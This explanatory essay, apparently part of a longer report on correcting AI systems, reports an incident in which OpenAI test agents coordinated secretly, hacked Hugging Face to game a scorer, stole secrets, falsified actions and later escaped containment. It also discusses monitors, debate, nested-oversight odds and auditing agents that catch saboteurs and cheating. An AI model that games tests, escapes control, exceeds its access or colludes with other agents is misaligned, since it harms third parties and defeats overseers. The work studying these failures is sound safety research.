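OpenAI noticed the behaviour early, but its staff did not connect what they had seen. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the staff on call had identified it in June.

The problem on 27 June was that staff decided to let the test continue even though they had an alert and a largely correct explanation for it. Like the FAA after the first 737 MAX crash, they had no rule that forced them to stop.

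The July fix dealt with one piece of compromised software. OpenAI says it did not yet understand the broader implications for containment and alignment. The agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI also had not completed the last step of the cycle, which is to confirm that the fix would hold against agents looking for another way out.

How fast the agents acted mattered much more in this failure than how fast AI capabilities were growing. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Capability growth does not explain the failure, because even at a doubling time of four months, capability grows only about 1.4 times in the 54 days between the partial notice in May and the detection in July. A company can correct its systems quickly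 compared with the pace of AI progress and still be far too slow to stop agents that are already misbehaving.

The delay may also have made the models worse. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and OpenAI had trained it while agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. Some agents were rewarded in training for answers they had obtained by cheating, which made future cheating more likely. OpenAI later found that elaborate cheating and serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one training run that contributed to the model. It thinks this may have influenced how the model behaved in the cybersecurity tests, in which case the failure left uncorrected in May helped to cause the larger one in July.

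### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Redwood is a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learned in six days at the company. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Once it was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

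The agents were trying to pass their test, but many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They looked for a general method of fooling the automated scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's figures support this explanation. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The effort was unnecessary, because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform, and most of them already had an answer it would have accepted.

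The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, and a few agents refused to join in. In this respect the incident was unusually easy to understand. But the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which was far too much for people to read. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

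Wijk and colleagues call these AI analysts "often-unreliable" and admit that some of the analysts' errors went unnoticed for a while. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Still, they say that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

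OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, almost all about the agents. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned remedies, and they could not query the main model. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag in the text.

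These terms left out why the warnings in May and June did not lead to a halt, which is what matters most for judging the process view. Almost everything known about that comes from OpenAI. Its account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But nobody independent has published a study of how OpenAI made its decisions.

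OpenAI became more open as the investigation went on. It had planned a two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It then invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much fuller set, and they substantially revised their report each time. In the version of the report on METR's site, the investigators write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

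### Two pauses and a faster alarm

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI had said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".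 The pause is evidence that a commitment to stop at a set capability level can work, at least for two weeks and for part of a company's research. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have paused because of the incident alone.

The changes to monitoring respond more directly to what went wrong. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It now requires monitoring whenever it gives a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol access to tools during training or testing. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing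 power as running the models it watches.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had by then studied the incident closely and used hindsight to improve its detection of this type of behaviour. The events of 27 June also show that an alert alone is not enough. The new rule about pausing is probably the more important change, because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it.

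The new arrangements were soon tested. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a human team received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools, until 1 October. OpenAI described this incident as less severe than the earlier one.

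IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had relied on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it. OpenAI may have had more trouble stopping the agent, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

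OpenAI spent the autumn on containment and on ways to stop a model quickly. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company moved its training offline and had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found further ways out, this time in a search OpenAI had set up for that purpose, a checking step that was missing in July.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 19 July, staff had taken more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests, and during that time agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's own stores. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and under the August rules, noticing a problem and deciding how to respond could still take an hour. 日本時事新聞's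 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically, without a human decision, if the monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

### Was this a success for correction?

On a favourable reading, the process worked much as its defenders would hope. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and treated it as one. It announced a costly pause four weeks after disclosing the attack, and within about two months it could alert a person to a similar failure in 18 minutes. It also published a record of its mistakes that other developers can learn from.

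Critics can reply that the correction came late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI looks quick if one counts from its disclosure on 21 July, but not from late May. By 21 July, Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI had little to gain from keeping quiet.

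The harm was also mild. The agents copied private data and source code from Hugging Face and stole many of its credentials, but OpenAI reports that they did not get altered code into any product and that its own customers' data were unaffected. The agents were trying to get a better test score, not to avoid being switched off, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive its human reviewers. They also planned the attack in writing, on a board that staff could read afterwards. MIRI worries about systems that would hide such plans until nobody could stop them, and this incident provides little reassurance about those.

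OpenAI chose the remedies for its own failure and decided when it was safe to resume training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some of their work but that "neither is stopping".

Outside authorities have been slower to act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. That was four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, or slightly more than one doubling. The Commission's enforcement powers began shortly after the attack, and it had reportedly questioned both companies by mid-October. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this kind of testing is not covered by the law because of a research exemption. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to do much about failures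 that happen before a model's release.

Both readings are partly right, because OpenAI corrected its systems badly before the attack became public and quite well afterwards. This one case is enough to refute sweeping claims on either side, since competent staff noticed a failure in June and did not act on it, yet by September OpenAI had shortened its response from weeks to minutes.

A single case is much weaker evidence of how often correction will succeed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar escapes in their own testing, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. These are only the incidents that somebody detected. Hugging Face spotted its intruders, but two companies that Anthropic's models had broken into did not know until Anthropic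 told them, according to 北京商报. Anthropic had found the intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

The September incident is also a limited test of what OpenAI had learned, because it closely resembled the earlier failure. In both cases an agent reached the internet when it should not have, and by September the company was watching for that. An unfamiliar failure would be a harder test. Training had also penalized the September model for this kind of escape, but it escaped anyway. OpenAI therefore abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more alignment training. So far, the company has more clearly improved at catching models that break out than at making them less likely to try.

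## Can people correct systems whose work they cannot evaluate?

Anyone who read the messages of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could see that the agents were breaking the rules. People will find it harder to correct an AI system if they can read all of its work but can't judge that work. How much harder depends on the work. A solved sudoku is hard to produce but easy to check. A long scientific analysis can take as much skill to check as to write. It takes years to find out how well a new way of teaching children to read worked.

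### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the clearest examples of AI work that people can check even when they could not have produced it. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a suitable programming language, such as Lean. In 2026, AI systems wrote some very long proofs in Lean.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete version in Lean in 11 days. This version has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's approach, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, a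 mathematician at Imperial College London who had been working on his own Lean proof.

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines. This work uncovered 34 noteworthy places where the experts' published arguments needed correction, along with many typos and similar errors.

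In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a new result about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that a pure version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

All three proofs passed the same kind of check. A small program at the core of Lean tests each step against fixed rules, so nobody has to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics. The guarantee depends on that program having no errors, and Lean has already had one bug that could have let a false proof through. Someone also has to be able to run the check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

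### What the checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they think it means. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). If someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and forgets that Lean's natural numbers include zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean will still accept it as a meaningful statement.

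That mistake would come to light quickly, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it is easier to prove than the intended one and the proof will pass. For example, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Their committee of five physicists and mathematicians wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's work passed them. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues said they were mainly checking by hand whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones. This took them about a month for one theorem.

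Reading the statement is sometimes a large job. To understand exactly what Axiom proved, a reader has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom could prove it, because a list that defined a group wrongly would probably leave out the real one, and the theorem would then be false. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't rule out definitions so loose that they make the theorem easy to prove.

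AI systems also produce more work than people have time to check. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Xena reports that around 45% came with some Lean code, but that the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code did not even state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Within days OpenAI withdrew three other papers over a misplaced minus sign. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes a topologist who complained that "we simply don't have the resources to correct the record", and a black hole specialist who found several papers too vague to contain a definite error.

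A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that has to translate a written argument into Lean can produce code that passes by changing the argument. The theorem may then be sound while the written explanation is wrong, which matters if people rely on that explanation to learn why the theorem holds.

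Many mathematicians care most about the explanation. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that famous problems were valuable because solving them usually required new ideas, which other people then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and argue that a flood of true-or-false answers could displace the work that produces understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. He says that no single person could fully absorb even the human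 proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and that it may take a whole community to interpret what an AI system produces.

A proof that people don't understand still helps a lot in correcting a system. They can use it to check whether the work was right, although they may not be able to say why, or to notice that a different theorem would have been more useful. The bigger limitation is that this kind of checking needs a precise definition of success. Programmers can use it to show that software meets a specification, but nobody can precisely specify good advice or a company run in the public interest, and most of what people want from AI is more like that.

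### Debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods that weaker judges use to supervise stronger systems. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) argues for these methods because having people constantly evaluate AI systems is expensive, and because some work is too complex for people to evaluate well, such as a long program or a summary of a book they have not read.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed one such method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has five steps:

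1. A person asks a question that they can't answer reliably themselves.
2. Two copies of an AI system give different answers.
3. The copies take turns to defend their own answer and attack the other.
4. The person decides which copy gave the more truthful and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner, so both copies get better at winning.

The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If they are, honesty is the best way to win, and the person only has to judge the point on which the two copies finally disagree. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. They can compare their figures at the halfway point. If the figures differ, the error is in the first half. Otherwise it is in the second. After about 20 halvings, they have narrowed the dispute to a single step, which the person can check by hand.

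Irving and colleagues proved an idealised version of this. A judge working alone can verify solutions that come with a short, checkable proof (a class of problems known as NP). By judging a debate between perfect players, the same judge could settle problems in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes working out who wins certain complicated board games. In a toy experiment, the researchers also had a simple program recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

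Later experiments used language. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. This is encouraging, but the debaters' advantage was access to the story, which they could quote to the judges. Judges would be in a much worse position if they had all the relevant material but could not understand it.

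In a calculation, the debaters can also always find the faulty step. This is not true of every argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, that a dishonest debater could give a long argument with a mistake somewhere inside it. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not locate the mistake, and both debaters looked equally lost to the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win without much more computing than its opponent. Their proof assumes, roughly, that the answer does not depend on tiny changes in how likely each part of the argument is to be true. It is still unknown whether real scientific or political arguments meet this condition.

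### Weak-to-strong training

Debate is a way of judging answers. Weak-to-strong training addresses the related problem of how to train a strong system when the only available teacher is weaker and makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small AI model in place of the human teacher.

They first trained the weak model on a task using correct answers. The weak model then labelled fresh examples, getting some of them wrong, and the researchers trained a much stronger model on those faulty labels. Finally they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. Their measure of success was the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

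share recovered = (strong model with weak teacher − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model taught by it scores 75%, and the strong model taught with correct answers scores 80%, the share of the gap recovered is 15/20, or three-quarters. A strong model that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

When researchers trained GPT-4 to answer language questions using labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered close to 80% when the training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep confident answers that disagreed with the weaker model's labels. The labels probably worked this well because GPT-4 could already do the tasks, so they only had to indicate which task to do, and random errors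 in them did little harm.

The results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where GPT-4 recovered only about a tenth of the gap with the plain method. Of the tasks tested, this one is closest to how developers train models to behave well. The method works best when the teacher's mistakes look like noise, but people make systematic mistakes, such as preferring flattery, and a strong model can learn those very accurately. The researchers could calculate the share recovered only because they had the correct answers, which someone training a truly superhuman system would not have.

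### How oversight fares as the gap widens

Both methods help a weaker judge somewhat, but it matters more whether they still help when the system gets stronger and the judge does not. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent. They rated the players with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 11 games. They then estimated how skill at each oversight game depends on a model's general ability. After testing the idea on a version of Nim, a simple game of taking counters from piles, they applied it to four games that more closely resemble real oversight: Debate; Mafia, a party game in which players try to spot hidden enemies; a game about finding backdoors in code; and Wargames.

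| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures are for nested oversight, in which people supervise a slightly stronger system, which supervises a stronger one, and so on up to the system they are worried about. The chances of success fall further when the top system is stronger. Games are a crude stand-in for real work, and the estimates come from models that are now old. But oversight does far better in debate than in the other games, so the form of oversight matters as well as the gap in capability.

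A small calculation shows why nesting helps only up to a point. Let G be the total gap in rating points, n the number of steps, and a the advantage the overseer has because its side of the game is easier. If the steps are equal and independent, and all of them have to succeed, the chance of success is:

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))]^n

The next table uses an advantage of 400 points, a number chosen for illustration and not taken from Engels and colleagues.

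| Steps | Gap of 400 points | Gap of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 48% | 33% |

Smaller steps are easier to supervise, but more steps mean more chances to fail. The best possible arrangement succeeds 58% of the time at the narrower gap and a third of the time at the wider one. If the overseer has no advantage, extra steps only lower the chance of success. For example, with a gap of 400, it falls from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

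Whether a 10% success rate is a serious problem depends on what people are trying to catch. If a system misbehaves often and each check has an independent 10% chance of noticing, 22 checks have about a 90% chance of catching it at least once. Repeated checks can therefore make up for weak overseers. But the checks may well not be independent, since a trick that fools an overseer once will probably fool it again. Repetition also doesn't help against a single action that does permanent harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly reports that weaker overseers kept a stronger agent's violations near a chosen rate of 10%, but that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

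### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Experiments like these are practice for a judgement Anthropic has to make each time it publishes a risk report. In these reports it estimates, among other things, how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe because they are misaligned. The August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one slightly more capable than Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support the lower rating.

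METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. METR based this mainly on what the models could not yet do, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

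The doubt about methods is the most serious of these findings. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and their tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch such a model 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about half a per cent. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a clean result means little until somebody knows how often the tests would miss a real problem. Researchers can investigate this by planting known faults in a model and seeing whether the tests detect them, but they can't be sure that faults that arise on their own in a stronger model would look the same.

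The evidence that convinced METR will not last, because it depends on what models can't do, and every increase in capability weakens it. If nothing better replaces it, METR or anyone else evaluating a model will eventually be able to say only that they found nothing wrong.

METR made a similar complaint earlier in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR could see unpublished material in that case too. So outside reviewers can correct a company by telling it that its argument is weak, even when they have no stronger argument to offer.

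### Work that takes years to judge

Some work is hard to evaluate only because its effects take years to appear. A tutoring program may raise test scores this year but leave children less able to concentrate at twenty. An AI system might recommend a pension reform that looks sound until the next recession. Smarter judges are of limited use in these cases because the evidence does not exist yet.

The usual way around this is to measure something that shows up sooner, but medicine has learned to be careful with such measures. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats can kill. The drugs did suppress them. But in a trial reported in 1989 that compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those on the placebo. The drugs had improved the early measure while increasing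 deaths, and nobody could have discovered that by examining the early measure more closely.

Training an AI system on an early measure would make such errors more likely, much as training on users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

Harms that appear late also lengthen the first step of the correction cycle. If the doubling time is four months, a harm that takes five years to appear comes 15 doublings after the decision that caused it. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, and the lesson may be of little use for current models. Training can also have delayed effects, and OpenAI suspects this happened with the cheating that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

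People can prepare by introducing a system in some places before others, which gives them a comparison, and by keeping records that would let a later investigator trace an effect to its cause. A health service that adopts an AI adviser in half its districts will learn more in three years than one that adopts it everywhere at once. But if the adviser is good, the other districts will go without its benefits for those three years, which is one reason organisations under competitive pressure rarely stagger adoption voluntarily.

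### How legislatures and courts govern experts

Defenders of the process view reply that people can hold experts to account without following their reasoning. Legislators do this with central bankers, and judges with surgeons, though they couldn't do the experts' jobs themselves. They look at outcomes, such as whether inflation stayed near its target or patients recovered. They require procedures, such as published minutes and second opinions. They also create incentives, so that an expert who deceives them risks losing money, a career or their freedom.

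Outsiders have also used such methods to evaluate computer programs without seeing how they work. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but only with written warnings about its limitations. Its maker kept the program's workings secret. Journalists still compared its predictions with what defendants went on to do and found large racial disparities, and researchers found that it was no more accurate than untrained volunteers told a few facts about each case.

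Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that this will carry over to superhuman systems. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, argues that theories of government implicitly assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. In existing institutions the gap is small enough that legislators with a few economists on their staff can question a central bank governor, recognise a poor answer and appoint somebody else. Transparency, the duty to answer questions and the threat of sanctions then work as separate checks, so even a secretive bank may have to face hostile questions in parliament.

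Rost argues that these checks stop being independent when the gap becomes radical, because all of them rely on the overseers' ability to evaluate performance. If people can't follow a system's reasoning, publishing it or questioning the system about it won't help them, and they won't know when to impose sanctions. Three checks that each miss a fifth of all problems will together miss fewer than one in a hundred if they are independent, but a fifth if they always fail on the same problems.

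Rost also expects it to become harder to judge systems by their outcomes. A very capable system may change so much about the world that nobody can say what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people will use to judge it. People would then need to know whether those measures still captured what they cared about, and the system might be the only one able to tell them. This is a more severe form of the problem of delayed effects.

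Rost's argument is about a single superhuman system that holds official authority, for instance over compliance with treaties, and Rost even grants that the system is trying to do its job. Most AI systems have no such authority. Still, Rost thinks checks will fail together wherever the gap widens faster than people's tools for interpreting AI improve, and METR's review looks like an early sign of this. Anthropic's tests, monitoring and published argument were supposed to be separate grounds for confidence, and METR found all three lacking at the same time.

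Rost distinguishes two reasons people may fail to follow a system's reasoning. They may lack the tools to see it, an engineering problem that better research could solve. Or they may see all of it and find that no human mind can follow it. Rost expects the second for any system that is useful because it thinks in ways people cannot, but concedes that the conclusion would change considerably if the first is the real obstacle. The computer-checked proofs suggest a third possibility, because people can be confident in what 43 million lines of Lean establish even though nobody can read them all. This approach works only where people can state precisely what they want.

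Rost may be too pessimistic about sanctions. Rost writes that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent is not a person, but developers replace models all the time, and GPT-4o was easier to remove in April 2025 than any central bank governor has been. Legislators can also aim their incentives at the company, whose managers do fear fines and lawsuits. But the managers then have to be able to tell what their systems are doing, and at OpenAI in June 2026 they couldn't.

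Another weakness of the comparison with experts is that legislators and judges seldom evaluate experts by themselves. A patient who sues a surgeon brings another surgeon to court as a witness. Members of parliament who distrust the central bank can consult the many economists who disagree with it, who can make their reputations by proving it wrong. This works because the experts are on a par with each other, so the public only needs to tell which of them to believe, much like the judge in a debate. Rost allows that several superhuman systems with different aims might check one another in a similar way, but leaves that case for separate study. In any field where AI has overtaken the best people, the rival experts would have to be AI systems too.

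## Can AI do the overseeing?

If only AI systems can competently question another AI system's work, people will have to leave some of the oversight to AI. Developers have already begun to do this, and AI systems now play some part in every step of the correction cycle, though a much smaller part in deciding than in the other steps.

| Step | What AI systems now do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
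| Noticing | Watch other models' reasoning and actions, and hold hundreds of test conversations at once | Choose what to look for and answer the alerts |
| Understanding | Read transcripts and reconstruct what happened | Choose the questions and spot-check the answers |
| Deciding | Draft statements that a divided group might accept | Decide |
| Acting | Invent and try out ways to retrain a faulty model | Choose the tests that a fix must pass, and approve its use |
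| Checking | Audit the retrained model | Test the auditors, for example with planted faults |

### The case for automating oversight

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up AI research and another in which AI systems help people handle capable AI safely. He is most afraid that the first loop will take off while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. He wants developers to hold capabilities back, but he worries that a long global pause will be hard to achieve, so he also wants AI to do as much safety research as people can safely get from it.

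Using AI for oversight is attractive because if AI shortened the correction cycle and the capability doubling time by the same factor, people would fall no further behind. For example, if an audit takes three months and capability doubles every four, capability grows by a factor of 1.7 during the audit. If everything happens four times faster, the audit takes about three weeks, capability doubles every month, and growth during the audit is the same. But if people have to do half of the audit and can't work any faster, it takes almost two months, and capability grows by a factor of 3.7. Automation therefore helps less when more of the cycle depends on people.

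### Monitors and auditors

OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to raise the alarm in September, and AI analysts did most of the reading for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Both were useful, but neither case shows how much AI overseers miss.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a research project at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for ways to retrain misbehaving models. Before each training run, one monitor read the agent's code and blocked forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. Another compared the code with the agent's written description of it. Afterwards, a third monitor scanned the whole record of the agent's work, including its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every record that looked suspicious and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%.

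In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it had tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it. The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitors detected, so the true rate may be higher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The agents were also copies of Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that checked their code and confirmed the cheating.

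Planting faults in a model gives researchers a better idea of what an overseer misses, because they know what it should find. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, introduced three agents. The first looks for a model's hidden goal. The second writes tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted. When Anthropic used the agents in its audit of Claude 4, the third found, among other things, a tendency that Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state, which researchers would have been unlikely to write a test for.

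Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool that automates most of such an audit. A person writes a short instruction about what to look for. Petri generates a realistic situation, runs the model in it, adapts to what the model does, and picks out the transcripts most worth reading.

A more demanding test used models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an auditing agent work together to examine five models. They identified all three saboteurs and cleared the two harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right only once in 32 tries, so this was probably not luck. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and people worry most about saboteurs that hide. Anthropic has since built AuditBench, a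 set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing agents on the same cases.

### Claude as a safety researcher

In April 2026 Anthropic gave AI a larger job, described in its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. Anthropic's researchers gave each copy a different and deliberately vague starting point. The copies then chose their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The only thing fixed was the goal of increasing the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered.

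*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the agents recovered 97% of the gap within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which recovered 23%.

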